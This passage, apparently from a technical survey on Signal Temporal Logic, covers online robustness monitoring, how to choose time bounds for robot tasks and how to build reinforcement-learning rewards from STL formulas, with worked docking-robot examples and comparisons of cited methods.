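Neither distance can be negative, so the docking margin can't exceed 0.5 and the clearance margin can't fall below −0.3. At 6 s, the interval is therefore −0.9 to 0.5 for F, −0.3 to 0.1 for G, and −0.9 to 0.1 for the whole formula. An endpoint is infinite only if the quantity itself is unbounded in that direction.

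A positive lower limit means the run will satisfy the formula whatever happens next, and a negative upper limit means the run will violate it. If zero lies between the limits, the run is undecided. At 8 s, for example, F is certain to be true, but the whole docking formula is still undecided because the robot could hit something in the last 2 seconds. If the clearance had dropped to 0.1 m at 4 s, the upper limit for the whole formula would have been −0.2 from then on, and a simulator could have stopped the run 6 seconds early.

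At 6 s, the end-of-recording convention gives F a score of −0.9, the lower limit of its interval, and G a score of 0.1, the upper limit. It scores the run as if events and violations that haven't happened by then never will.

The limits allow for every continuation, including physically impossible ones. Suppose a robot that can travel at most 0.6 m per second is still 2 m from the dock at 9 s. It can get no closer than 1.4 m in the remaining second, so it has already failed. But the rules allow d to jump to zero, so the run stays undecided until 10 s. An engineer who knows the robot's top speed can safely use it to narrow the range of future margins. Another approach is to predict the rest of the signal with a model and score the prediction, but Deshmukh and colleagues warn that one can't formally trust such a score while data are missing.

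Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give the exact range of possible final scores. This is true for the docking formula, but the range can be too wide if two predicates use the same signal. Suppose a robot has to be between 2 and 3 m along a corridor at some future moment, written (x ≥ 2) ∧ (x ≤ 3). Its best possible score is 0.5, at x = 2.5. The rules put no upper limit on either predicate's margin, so they put none on the conjunction's score, even though the two margins can't both be large at once. The true range always lies inside the computed one, so the extra width can delay a verdict without making it wrong.

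### Updating the limits as data arrive

The algorithm by Deshmukh and colleagues avoids recomputing everything after each sample. For each subformula, it keeps a list with a lower and an upper limit for each moment that affects the final result. When a sample arrives, it replaces the unknown margins for that moment with the measured ones, then updates the lists from the predicates outwards. For F and G, it uses the same moving-window method as the offline algorithm, once for the lower limits and once for the upper limits. An entry is final when its two limits are equal.

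They used the algorithm to cut short simulations of car systems and simulations in an automatic grading system for an online course.

The algorithm requires every operator to have a finite interval. If the outermost operator were an unbounded G, the algorithm could never discard the values it stores for the formulas inside it, and its lists would grow without end. At ten samples a second, they would gain 36,000 entries an hour for each predicate.

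### Monitoring without a bound

Some unbounded formulas need very little memory all the same. To monitor G (c ≥ 0.3), it is enough to store the lowest clearance margin so far and compare each new margin with it. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory for the following formulas, where φ and ψ are single predicates:

| Formula | Example | What the monitor stores |
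|---|---|---|
| G φ | Always keep clear of obstacles | The lowest margin so far |
| F φ | Reach the dock eventually | The highest margin so far |
| φ U ψ | Keep clear until docked | Two numbers |
| G (φ ∨ F ψ) or F (φ ∧ G ψ) | Stop at some point after every alarm | One number |
| G F φ or F G φ | Keep returning to the dock | Nothing except the latest margin |
| F (φ ∧ F ψ) or G (φ ∨ G ψ) | Visit one place and then another | Two numbers |

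For φ U ψ, the monitor stores the lowest margin of φ so far and the highest score so far for reaching ψ. The score at each sample is the smaller of that lowest margin and the current margin of ψ. For (c ≥ 0.3) U (d ≤ 0.5) on the docking run, sampled every 2 seconds, the highest score rises from −4.5 at the start to −0.9 at 6 s and 0.1 at 8 s. This matches the earlier backward calculation, but the monitor can compute it before the recording ends.

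Programmers should take this rule from the pseudocode that Deshmukh and colleagues give for until, rather than from a formula in one of their proofs that also includes the margin of ψ in the running minimum. On the docking run, that formula's value would stay at −4.5 forever, because the robot starts far from the dock.

In the alarm example, the monitor needs to store only one number, T. The formula G (alarm → F stopped) is the same as G (¬alarm ∨ F stopped), so φ is "no alarm" and ψ is "stopped". At each sample, the monitor takes the smaller of T and the margin of φ, then sets T to the larger of that result and the margin of ψ. As before, "no alarm" has margin +∞ when the alarm is off and −∞ when it is on, and the margin for "stopped" is 0.02 minus the speed.

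| Sample | Alarm | Speed (m/s) | Margin for "stopped" | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 0.5 | −0.48 | +∞ |
| 2 | On | 0.5 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| 3 | Off | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 4 | Off | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Off | 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.02 |

T starts at +∞ because no alarm has gone off yet. The alarm makes T negative until the robot stops. When the robot drives off again at sample 5, T isn't affected because no alarm is pending.

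These monitors compute the score that the run would have if the recording ended now. That score can still change, so a small memory doesn't provide the guaranteed verdict that a time bound would. The extreme case is G F (d ≤ 0.5), which is true of an endless run if the robot keeps returning to the dock forever. On a finite recording, its score is just the docking margin at the last moment, because no later moments follow. F G (d ≤ 0.5), which means the robot eventually stays at the dock for good, has the same score. For a patrol robot that visits the dock every 4 seconds, the score changes sign at every arrival and departure, regardless of how many visits the robot has made.

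Deshmukh and colleagues extend the result to the case where φ and ψ are themselves temporal formulas, provided both have finite horizons and successive samples are at least a known time Δ apart. If w is the longest horizon involved, the memory needed is proportional to w/Δ, rounded up, and doesn't depend on the length of the run.

In the requirement for a robot on permanent duty, G (alarm → F[0,5] stopped), the part inside G has a horizon of 5 s, so its value is final for every moment more than 5 seconds in the past. The monitor keeps only the minimum of these final values. It keeps separate entries for the last 5 seconds, because the robot may still have time to respond. At ten samples a second, that makes about 50 entries for each subformula, however long the robot has been running.

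The condition on Δ limits how many samples can fall within those 5 seconds. Without this limit, a sensor that reports every change could send any number of readings in that time, and the monitor might have to store any number of alarms with different deadlines.

The bound on the inner F lets the monitor determine that the robot has missed a deadline, but it requires more memory. The unbounded version of the alarm formula stores one number, while the 5-second version stores about 50 entries for each subformula and a 10-minute version about 6,000.

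The list of formulas isn't exhaustive. If a requirement joins several of them with "and", a monitor can track each one separately and take the lowest score. Visiting three places in order, F (p ∧ F (q ∧ F r)), isn't on the list because the part after p has no finite horizon, but the method for two places extends to it if the monitor stores one more number. The monitor then keeps the best score so far for visiting the first place, the first two in order, and all three in order.

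## Setting time bounds for a task that has no deadline

The 5-second bound in the alarm rule might come from a safety standard or the distance the robot needs to stop. Many tasks have no such basis for a bound. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to put a beer in a fridge. It has to open the door, place the beer on a shelf and close the door, perhaps at an acceptable speed, but the beer doesn't have to be inside by a particular time. If every temporal operator must have a bound, the designer has to invent a time limit for each step. If a limit is shorter than the hardware allows, no policy can satisfy the formula, even though the robot can do the task.

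They want a language in which temporal operators can have time bounds but don't need them. Some definitions of STL already make bounds optional, but the argument still applies to tools that accept only finite intervals and to designers who want a guaranteed verdict.

### Deadlines that are too short

The docking robot starts 5 m from the dock and has to come within 0.5 m of it. If its top speed is 0.6 m/s, it needs at least 4.5/0.6 = 7.5 s. With a deadline of 6 s, the closest it can get is 1.4 m, so no policy it learns can achieve a robustness above −0.9.

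If the deadline is impossible, every policy has a satisfaction rate of zero, and the safety requirement no longer affects the score. The docking margin always masks the clearance margin, because even a collision gives a clearance margin of only −0.3. If the simulator lets the robot pass through obstacles, a robot that drives straight through one scores −0.9, while one that loses half a second going around it scores −1.2. Li and colleagues used this kind of simulation for an arm because they found that it helped learning more than restarting after each contact.

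Impossible deadlines are harder to spot when the robot has to accelerate. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) describes a robot that must travel 5 m along one axis and 7 m along another within 2 s, then stay in the target region for 8 s. It starts at 1 m/s along each axis, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and has a top speed of 2 m/s on each. It can cover at most 3.5 m per axis in 2 s, and it needs at least 3.75 s to cover 7 m. Malik notes that such errors are frequent when language models write the deadlines. To turn "put the beer in the fridge" into bounded STL, a model must supply time bounds that the sentence doesn't contain.

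Software can repair some of these formulas. Malik's procedure extends the deadline in this example from 2 s to 16.6 s and keeps the 8-second stay. The new deadline is far longer than the necessary 3.75 s because the procedure uses a cautious estimate of how quickly the robot can reach the region. The calculation takes about a quarter of a millisecond, whereas an older method that Malik reimplemented for comparison took about a second. The older method shortened the stay to 6.2 s, and its path went 5 mm outside the region between two samples. Both methods need equations of motion, which the designer of a learning agent may not have.

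Another approach is to search for the plan that changes the time intervals least. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* lengthens the intervals of F and shortens those of G. Without a limit, this could stretch F[5,10] until an event at time 100 counted as success, so the designer must also choose a tolerance. The method drops any subtask that exceeds it. With a tolerance of 50%, the docking robot's 6 s deadline could move to about 9 s, which is enough.

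### Deadlines that are too long

A generous deadline, such as F[0,60] (d ≤ 0.5), is an obvious way to avoid an impossible one, but it gives an agent that learns from the score no incentive to finish sooner. A robot that comes to rest 0.2 m from the dock scores 0.3 whether it stops there at 8 s or at 59 s.

The time robustness that Wang and colleagues maximise does distinguish the two robots. If both make their final approach at 0.6 m/s, they come within 0.5 m of the dock at 7.5 s and 58.5 s, so their time robustness is 52.5 s and 1.5 s. Extending the deadline to 100 s would add 40 s to both values without changing their order. The invented deadline therefore matters less, as long as both robots meet it. However, maximising time robustness favours faster arrival, which may not have been part of the original task.

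A longer deadline also lengthens the horizon, the training episodes and any stored history. A robot that gets stuck on the carpet at 5 s doesn't violate the specification until the deadline at 60 s.

A longer interval makes G stricter. An engineer who changes both intervals in the docking formula from 10 s to 60 s makes the docking part easier but adds 50 seconds of required clearance. A robot that docks at 8 s now fails if someone stands too close to it at 40 s. If clearance matters only on the way to the dock, the engineer can use (c ≥ 0.3) U[0,60] (d ≤ 0.5), which requires clearance only until the robot arrives.

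### A limit for each step

Suppose the designer allows 10 s to open the fridge, 10 s to place the beer and 5 s to shut the door:

F[0,10] (open ∧ F[0,10] (placed ∧ F[0,5] shut))

Here "open" and "shut" describe the door, and "placed" means the beer is on the shelf. A robot that takes 12, 4 and 3 s finishes in 19 s, within the total of 25 s, but it violates the formula because the door is still shut at 10 s.

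Finishing the later steps early can't make up for opening the door late, but time left over from opening the door extends the time allowed for the later steps. If the robot takes 4, 15 and 3 s, the formula is true even though placing the beer takes 5 s longer than its limit. The door is still open at 10 s, so the second window can start then and run to 20 s, and the beer is on the shelf at 19 s. As long as the door stays open and the beer stays put, the three limits work as deadlines of 10, 20 and 25 s from the start. A designer who wants to limit each step separately has to use the instant at which the door opens instead of the condition that it is open.

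If only the total matters, one limit is enough:

F[0,25] (placed ∧ shut) ∧ (¬placed U[0,25] open)

The F part requires the beer to be inside with the door shut by 25 s. The until part requires the door to open before the beer is on the shelf. A real fridge enforces that order, but a simulator that lets the arm pass through the door does not. The until part uses the same 25 s bound, so the designer chooses only one number. The run of 12, 4 and 3 s now passes, and the horizon is still 25 s. Giving each of the three nested operators a 25 s interval would wrongly allow the task to take up to 75 s.

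Separate limits can reveal a failure sooner. With the nested formula, a monitor can stop a run at 10 s if the door is still shut, while under the single limit a stuck robot's run remains undecided until 25 s. A step may also need its own limit. If the fridge shouldn't stay open for more than 15 s, the designer can add G[0,25] (open → F[0,15] shut), which the 19 s run satisfies because the door is open for only 7 s.

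Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016) designed a language for tasks done in sequence in *Time Window Temporal Logic*. Each task has its own time window, which starts when the previous task finishes. The deadline covers the whole task, so "stay at A for 4 steps within 10" is written with a 10. In STL, the same task is F[0,6] G[0,4] A, because a stay that begins after step 6 would end after step 10. An engineer who writes F[0,10] G[0,4] A instead allows up to 14 steps.

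Their language also gives each deadline a slack, which is the extra time a run needs, or a negative number if it finishes early. For the fridge run, the slacks are 2, −6 and −2 s. Vasile and colleagues judge a run by its largest slack, here 2 s, so this run counts as late. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) adds the slacks up instead. If time saved counts as negative, the sum is −6 s, which matches the 6 s left over from the budget of 25 s. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that slack variables work for any bounded specification with explicit time parameters, not only in this language.

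### Replies to the fridge argument

Splitting the time budget between steps is the most damaging problem the argument raises, and also the easiest to avoid. STL with mandatory bounds requires a number on every temporal operator, but those numbers don't have to divide the task into steps. Choosing the one remaining number is still difficult.

Leaving out the time bound also causes a problem, because an unbounded "eventually" tolerates any delay. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) describes an extension of LTL that addresses this with a "prompt-eventually" operator. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) defines the operator to require the event within some number of steps k, which the formula doesn't fix. Suppose a robot answers its first alarm after 1 second, its second after 2, its third after 3, and so on forever.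 It satisfies "every alarm is eventually answered", but it violates the prompt version because no single k covers all its delays. The prompt version therefore rules out ever-growing delays without an invented number, though k could still be a week. It doesn't help with a single docking run, because any robot that arrives does so after some finite number of steps.

Many tasks do have deadlines. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical monitoring and industrial automation as areas where correct behaviour depends on strict time bounds. Vasile and Belta, two of the three people who made the fridge argument, published their language for time windows in the same year as that argument, with examples such as servicing one place within 5 time units of visiting another. These examples don't contradict Li and colleagues, who say only that tasks without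 hard time constraints are quite common in robotics.

A stronger reply is that training episodes end anyway. Li and colleagues' formulas have no time bounds, but their robot learned to put bread in a toaster in episodes of 100 steps, about 6 seconds each. Their simulated tasks had 200 and 500 steps. A robot arm that needed 10 seconds to reach the toaster would have failed every episode. Similarly, a docking robot that trains in 6 s episodes gets at best −0.9 for F (d ≤ 0.5), just as it does with the explicit deadline. Without a bound in the formula, the designer still limits the time by choosing the episode length. But the designer doesn't have to set a limit for each part of the task, and this practical decision about training stays separate from the statement of the task.

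The last reply is that a generous limit is as easy to write as a tight one. This is a good answer for tasks like the fridge, where an hour would be too long but the difference between 20 and 40 seconds hardly matters, but a poor one for the alarm rule, where each extra second in the bound lets the robot move for a second longer. There also has to be enough time to run the longer episodes. Ten thousand episodes of 60 s take about 167 hours on a physical robot, compared with about 28 hours for episodes of 10 s.

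### Measuring how long the task takes

Dividing distance by top speed gives the shortest possible time, but obstacles can make that time unrealistic. If the docking robot has to follow a 6 m path around furniture, it needs 10 s instead of 7.5 s, which leaves no spare time before the original deadline.

The starting position matters too. From 8 m away, the robot needs at least 12.5 s. It can reach the dock in 10 s only if it starts within 6.5 m, so if half of the training episodes start farther away, no policy can have a satisfaction rate above 50%. The rate would then reflect the choice of starting points as much as the robot's skill. One remedy is to give each episode a time allowance A, such as twice the shortest possible time, and add it to the signal along with a clock T. The deadline in the formula F[0,60] ((d ≤ 0.5) ∧ (T ≤ A)) then varies by episode, while the horizon stays at 60 s.

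If a working controller exists, the designer can time it to set the deadline. Suppose it completes the task 20 times under the same conditions, and the designer uses the slowest time as the deadline. The next run is as likely as any of those 20 to be the slowest of the 21, so it has about a 1 in 21 chance of missing the deadline. Runs that never finish have to count as misses. If 5 of 25 runs got stuck and the designer timed only the other 20, the controller would seem to meet the deadline about 95% of the time, when the true figure is nearer 76%.

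Timing the learning agent itself is less reliable. A designer could train it with a 60 s deadline, measure its arrival times and then shorten the deadline. But the first round of training doesn't reward speed, so an agent that arrives in 40 s may be able to arrive in 10 s. The measurement is more useful if that round also rewards early arrival, for example through time robustness.

### Finding the bound from good runs

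A designer who can recognise good runs can calculate a bound from them. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, introduced parametric STL, in which letters can replace the thresholds and time bounds of a formula. F[0,s] (d ≤ p), for instance, leaves both the deadline s and the distance p open. The validity domain of a run is the set of all values of s and p for which the run satisfies the formula. The docking run gives these shortest deadlines:

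| Distance p (m) | Shortest deadline s (s) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 8 |

No deadline works for a distance below 0.2 m, because the robot never gets that close.

Asarin and colleagues first calculated such domains exactly, with algebra on inequalities, but this quickly became too slow. For a formula about a signal that settles again after a disturbance, the calculation took 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities on a recording with 16 samples, and it didn't finish within 10 minutes on one with 32. Their other method, which tries values and checks the resulting formulas, handled 1,024 samples.

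The search is efficient because most parameters have a fixed polarity: raising them always makes the formula easier to satisfy, or always harder. If the docking run meets a deadline of 30 s, it meets every longer one, so the search can discard those and try 15 s next. Ten checks find the shortest deadline between 0 and 60 s to within a tenth of a second. A parameter that moves a whole window, as in F[s,s+1], may have no fixed polarity. If a robot visits the dock briefly and leaves, it satisfies the formula only when the window overlaps the visit, so s can be too low or too high.

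A formula with several open parameters may have no single tightest version. In *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) tighten one parameter at a time, in an order the user chooses. Suppose the docking search starts with a distance of 2 m and a deadline of 10 s. Tightening the deadline first gives F[0,5] (d ≤ 2), which leaves no room to tighten the distance. If the distance is tightened first, the result is F[0,8] (d ≤ 0.2). A robot that never docks could satisfy the first formula. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) warns that this kind of search implicitly gives one parameter priority over the others. A designer who knows that docking means coming within 0.5 m should fix that distance and leave only the deadline open.

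The tightest deadline, 7.5 s, also leaves no margin, because the docking run scores 0 with it. Maximising robustness doesn't identify a single deadline either, because every deadline from 8 s upwards gives 0.3. Jin and colleagues make the same point about speed limits: a car satisfies "never above 200 mph" with high robustness, but we learn little about the car from that. Asarin and colleagues call tightness and robustness conflicting goals and suggest presenting the trade-offs between them. For a deadline, the designer can take the tightest value and add an allowance, such as 20%.

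### When the examples are slow

If a time bound has to fit every demonstration, the slowest one sets it. Suppose three people steer the robot to the dock in 7.5, 9 and 14 s. The tightest deadline that fits all three is 14 s, and a robot trained with it can get a full score while taking almost twice as long as the fastest person. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) notes that experts find it hard to demonstrate accurate time constraints, and that demonstrations may leave room for faster execution. Its method uses an STL formula to refine the timing of skills learned from demonstrations, so the time limits come from the new task's requirements.

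Separate limits for each step make the problem worse. Suppose one person takes 12, 4 and 3 s for the three fridge steps and another takes 5, 9 and 4 s. If each window starts when the previous step finishes, the tightest limits that fit both runs are 12, 9 and 4 s. These add up to 25 s, although neither person took more than 19 s in total.

Discarding poor examples helps if the designer can identify them. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use STL to rank demonstrations by quality. For a task without a deadline, the designer could rank runs with a formula about clearance or spilled beer, then take the time bound from the best ones. The designer could also learn only the order of events. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) infers LTL formulas from successful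 demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator was trying to minimise some uncertain cost. LTL has no deadlines, so the learned formula doesn't reproduce the demonstrator's slowness, but any time limit has to come from elsewhere.

Successful runs don't show what would be too slow. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, warn that learning from positive examples alone can produce formulas that are too general. Choosing the tightest values guards against this, but those values depend on the runs available. If the designer also labels a 30 s run as unacceptable, the deadline must lie between 14 and 30 s. Labelling a recording as too slow is still a judgement about time, though people may find it easier than naming a number in advance.

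Too few examples can make the deadline too short. Three quick runs from 5 m away, for instance, can yield a deadline that is impossible to meet from 8 m. A program by Jin and colleagues reduces this risk when a simulation of the system is available. It finds the tightest values that fit the runs so far, then searches for a simulated run that violates the resulting formula. If it finds one, it adds that run to the examples and repeats the process. Otherwise, it returns the formula. The program searches by minimising robustness from many starting points. This can miss a violation, so the bound may still be too short for a rare run.

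A more basic limitation for learning agents is that this loop describes the controller inside the simulation, so the designer needs a controller before the loop can suggest a deadline for training one. A slow controller gives a long time bound, just as a slow demonstrator does. If the deadline keeps growing until it reaches the length of the simulation, the controller may sometimes fail to finish, and the designer should look at those runs before choosing any deadline. Jin and colleagues used mining in a similar way to look for bugs and found one in a prototype diesel engine controller, which the controller's designer confirmed.

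## Training an agent on time-bounded formulas

The simplest way to train an agent on a time-bounded formula is to let it act until the end of the horizon, compute the robustness ρ of the run, and give the agent ρ as its reward for the last step and 0 for every earlier step. Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, trained an agent this way on a simple video game. The agent has to be in a green square at some point between steps 92 and 165, and in a second version it must also stay out of a red one. When the episode ends at step 195, the agent receives the robustness, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, as its reward.

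This reward adds no parameters to the formula for the designer to tune. Discounting doesn't distort it either, because it shrinks the only reward by the same factor in every episode of the same length. But the reward is sparse. The docking robot sends 100 motor commands and gets a single reward of 0.1. That value comes from the clearance at 4 s, yet the commands sent after 4 s receive the same credit as those that steered the robot past the obstacle. The agent can separate them only by comparing many episodes, and masking slows this down.

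The agent could instead receive a provisional score as its reward at every step. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, argue that this works poorly for formulas that cover a whole episode, because the score in the middle of a run is a poor guide to the final verdict. They prefer formulas with short horizons, which they evaluate over a sliding window to detect events. These events move the agent through a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages, which the designer must define, with a reward for each transition.

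### Why the current state is not enough

The other difficulty is that the right action can depend on the agent's history. Suppose a robot in a 10 m corridor has to reach A, at the left end, and then B, at the right end. When it stands in the middle, it should go left if it hasn't been to A yet and right if it has. A policy that observes only the position must do the same thing in both cases. If it goes left, the robot never gets from A to B. If it goes right, a robot that starts in the middle never gets to A. A policy that chooses at random can succeed by luck, but no policy without memory can succeed reliably.

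The agent also predicts reward less accurately, because the middle of the corridor leads to a high reward in some episodes and a low one in others, for a reason the agent can't observe. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can destabilise algorithms that learn by predicting future reward, or even make them diverge.

The agent also needs to know how much time is left. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) gives the example F[0,T] (x > 3) with the agent at x = 2. With one step left, the agent must move straight to x > 3, while at the start it can move away and come back.

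Curry and Speranzon's agent receives the 10 most recent frames of the game, and a marker on the screen shows when the time window is open. After 10 steps, those frames no longer show a visit to the green square, but this doesn't matter because the task requires nothing after the visit. If the task were "reach A, then B", the same agent would have no record of reaching A after 10 steps.

### A window of past states

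Aksaray and colleagues restore the missing memory by treating the last τ states together as one enlarged state. They call the result a τ-MDP, after the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with the Markov property. Their method covers formulas with one outer operator, F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, and the window only has to be long enough to judge φ:

τ = ⌈h/Δt⌉ + 1

Here h is the horizon of φ, Δt is the time between steps, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the reach-and-stay formula F[0,10] G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5), h is 5 s, so a robot that acts once a second needs 6 states and one that acts ten times a second needs 51. Wang and colleagues note that a formula that isn't enclosed in one outer temporal operator needs a window covering its entire horizon. The docking formula is one of these, since it joins two operators with "and". If the designer wants the policy to tolerate a delay,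 the window must be longer by that delay.

Aksaray and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating future reward for every pair of state and action. The table grows exponentially with τ. If the designer divides the distance to the dock into 20 levels, a window of 6 states has 20⁶ = 64 million combinations, and one of 51 states has about 2 × 10⁶⁶. Many of these are physically impossible because the robot can't jump across the room in one step. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid of 16 cells could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, so only 676 of the 4,096 sequences of three cells could occur. If the docking robot can change its distance by at most one level per step, about 10²⁵ sequences of 51 states are still possible.

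The window is enough to evaluate φ, but the outer operator takes a maximum or minimum over the whole episode, while reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Aksaray and colleagues replace the maximum or minimum with the log-sum-exp approximation, then drop its logarithm and constant factor, which leaves a sum with one term per step. For an outer F, the reward at each step is e^(βr), where r is the robustness of φ on the current window. For an outer G, the reward is −e^(−βr). The agent now gets feedback at every step, and it no longer needs a clock, because arriving early brings more steps with a high reward.

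Dropping the logarithm can change which of two policies has the higher mean score, although it can't change which of two runs scores higher, because the logarithm is an increasing function. For example, suppose the formula is F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5), in the version of the method that scores each step 1 for true and 0 for false. One policy passes through the dock zone for a single step in every episode. Another reaches it in only half of the episodes but then stays for 10 steps. The second policy's mean score is about five times as high, although it satisfies the formula in only 50% of episodes and the first does so in 100%. Aksaray and colleagues state that the loss in satisfaction probability is at most ln(T − τ + 2)/β, with T in steps, which would be about 0.09 here for β = 50. Their proof relies on the missing logarithm making no difference to the mean, so the bound doesn't hold in general.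 The problem disappears if the robot can both arrive reliably and stay, as it usually can.

Aksaray and colleagues also compared a reward for satisfaction with a reward for robustness. On the 16-cell grid, the agent had to visit two regions, A and B, at least once in every window of two steps, and each chosen move succeeded 93% of the time. After 2,000 episodes, which took about six minutes, the policy trained on satisfaction met the formula in 73.2% of 500 runs and the one trained on robustness in 93.6%. They attribute the difference to the fact that a near miss earns a higher robustness reward than a run that fails badly, while an agent with a true-or-false reward searches at random until it first succeeds.

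### Flags in place of the window

Judging reach-and-stay doesn't require most of the window. If the robot has to stay at the dock for 5 seconds, it is enough to know how long it has been there. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the stored states with one number between 0 and 1, called a flag, for each subformula. The enlarged model is called an F-MDP.

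At one step per second, the flag for G[0,5] (d ≤ 0.5) rises by 0.2 for each sample at the dock and drops to 0 when the robot leaves. Once the flag has reached 1, one more sample at the dock satisfies the subformula. A visit sets the flag for F[0,5] to 1, and the flag then falls by 0.2 per step until the visit is too old to count. The published update rule swaps min and max by mistake. As printed, it would make the flag for F drop to 0 one step after a visit and the flag for G jump to 1 after a single sample at the dock.

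At ten steps a second, the flag for the 5-second stay has 51 possible values, so 20 distance levels give 20 × 51 = 1,020 states in place of some 10²⁵ sequences. Venkataraman and colleagues measured the saving on a patrol task with 36 cells, in which the agent had to visit two regions at least once in every window of h steps. They trained for 10,000 episodes:

| | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
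| States with flags | 324 | 900 | 1,296 |
| Training time with flags | 6 min | 18 min | 24 min |
| Training time with stored states | 21 min | 290 min | Out of memory |
| Satisfaction rate with flags | 68% | 82% | 84% |

Widening the window made the task easier because the agent had more freedom about when to visit each region, but it also required more memory. The extra memory added little training time with flags, but with stored states, widening the window from 2 to 4 steps multiplied training time by about 14.

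Flags work only for formulas with two temporal layers. The outer layer is an F or G, and the inner layer is a combination of F and G operators that apply directly to predicates. The fridge formula nests three F operators, so it has one layer too many. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this limit by using an automaton with clocks.

Even with two layers, flags can indicate success when events happen in the wrong order. For example, F[0,20] (G[0,1] A ∧ F[0,10] B) requires the robot to stay at A for a second and to be at B within 10 seconds of the start of that stay. But both flags are computed from the recent past, so they indicate success when the robot has just spent a second at A and was at B at some point in the last 10 seconds, which is the reverse order. This happens because the two subformulas have different horizons. In Venkataraman and colleagues' experiments the horizons are equal, and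 the flags are correct.

### Funnels

Another way to avoid storing history is to turn the deadline into a requirement on the current state that tightens over time. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a funnel, a curve g(t) that shrinks exponentially:

g(t) = (g₀ − g∞) e^(−lt) + g∞

The required margin at time t is ρmax − g(t), where ρmax is the largest margin the predicate can have. The reward is the robot's current margin minus the required one. The designer picks a moment inside the formula's time window and sets l so that the required margin reaches 0 at that moment. For G, that moment has to be the start of the window, because the predicate must hold throughout the window.

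For F[0,10] (d ≤ 0.5), the best margin is 0.5 and the worst is −4.5 if the robot never gets farther than 5 m away, so g starts at 5. With g∞ = 0.1 and the required margin reaching 0 at 10 s, l is about 0.25, and the docking run scores as follows:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required margin (m) | −4.5 | −2.57 | −1.40 | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Actual margin (m) | −4.5 | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
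| Reward | 0 | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The robot docks on time, although it is outside the funnel for most of the trip. The exponential curve requires 1.9 m of progress in the first 2 seconds, which is more than a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s can cover. Staying inside the funnel guarantees that a run meets the deadline, but a run can meet it without doing so.

In episodes of fixed length, the required margin doesn't affect which policy is best, because it depends only on time and so subtracts the same total from every run. The best policy maximises the sum of the current margins, 0.5 − d, which means minimising the total distance to the dock. For this formula, the funnel is equivalent to the hand-written reward that subtracts d at every step.

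Saxena and colleagues nevertheless report that a simulated robot with two places to visit failed to learn its task when they removed the funnel. Only one operator was active at a time in that task, so the funnel couldn't have changed the best policy in episodes of fixed length. It may have made the best policy easier to find, but they show only one path for each version, so the difference could also be due to chance. The funnel has a clearer role when time windows overlap, because the reward is then the smallest of the active operators' rewards, and the funnels affect which one is smallest.

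They also compared funnels with flags on the task of staying within 1 m of a point for 200 steps. After about four hours of training each, the funnel policy had a robustness of 0.938, close to the maximum of 1, and the flag policy had 0.102. Both policies satisfied the formula. The flag method rewards only satisfaction, so its agent had no reason to move towards the centre.

Funnels handle "or" between predicates, but they can't handle a time window that opens when another event happens. For example, they can represent "reach A between 0 and 50 s and B between 50 and 90 s", but not "reach B within 40 s of reaching A", because the curve for B would have to start when the agent reaches A, and that time isn't known in advance.

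### Tubes

The 2026 method of Jagabathula and colleagues removes this restriction by handling the logic before training starts. It uses a tube, a region that changes over time, and every run that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For the docking run, the closeness theorem shows that a band of 0.09 m around the path is a valid tube.

For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is k(r(t) − distance from the centre), where k is a scaling gain. For a box-shaped tube, each dimension contributes its distance to the nearer wall, with a minus sign if the robot is outside. The agent observes its state and the time, and needs no history. Nested operators and overlapping windows don't complicate the reward, because the tube's shape already accounts for them.

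Jagabathula and colleagues tested three simulated systems:

| System | Task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Stay in one region from 15 to 20 s, reach another between 33 and 35 s, avoid obstacles | About 1 min | About 1 hour |
| Cart with a pole | Swing the pole up within 5 s, keep it balanced, visit two positions on schedule | About 25 s | About 15 min |
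| Spacecraft | Reach either of two regions between 7 and 8 s, then a third between 14 and 15 s | 0.91 s | About 15 min |

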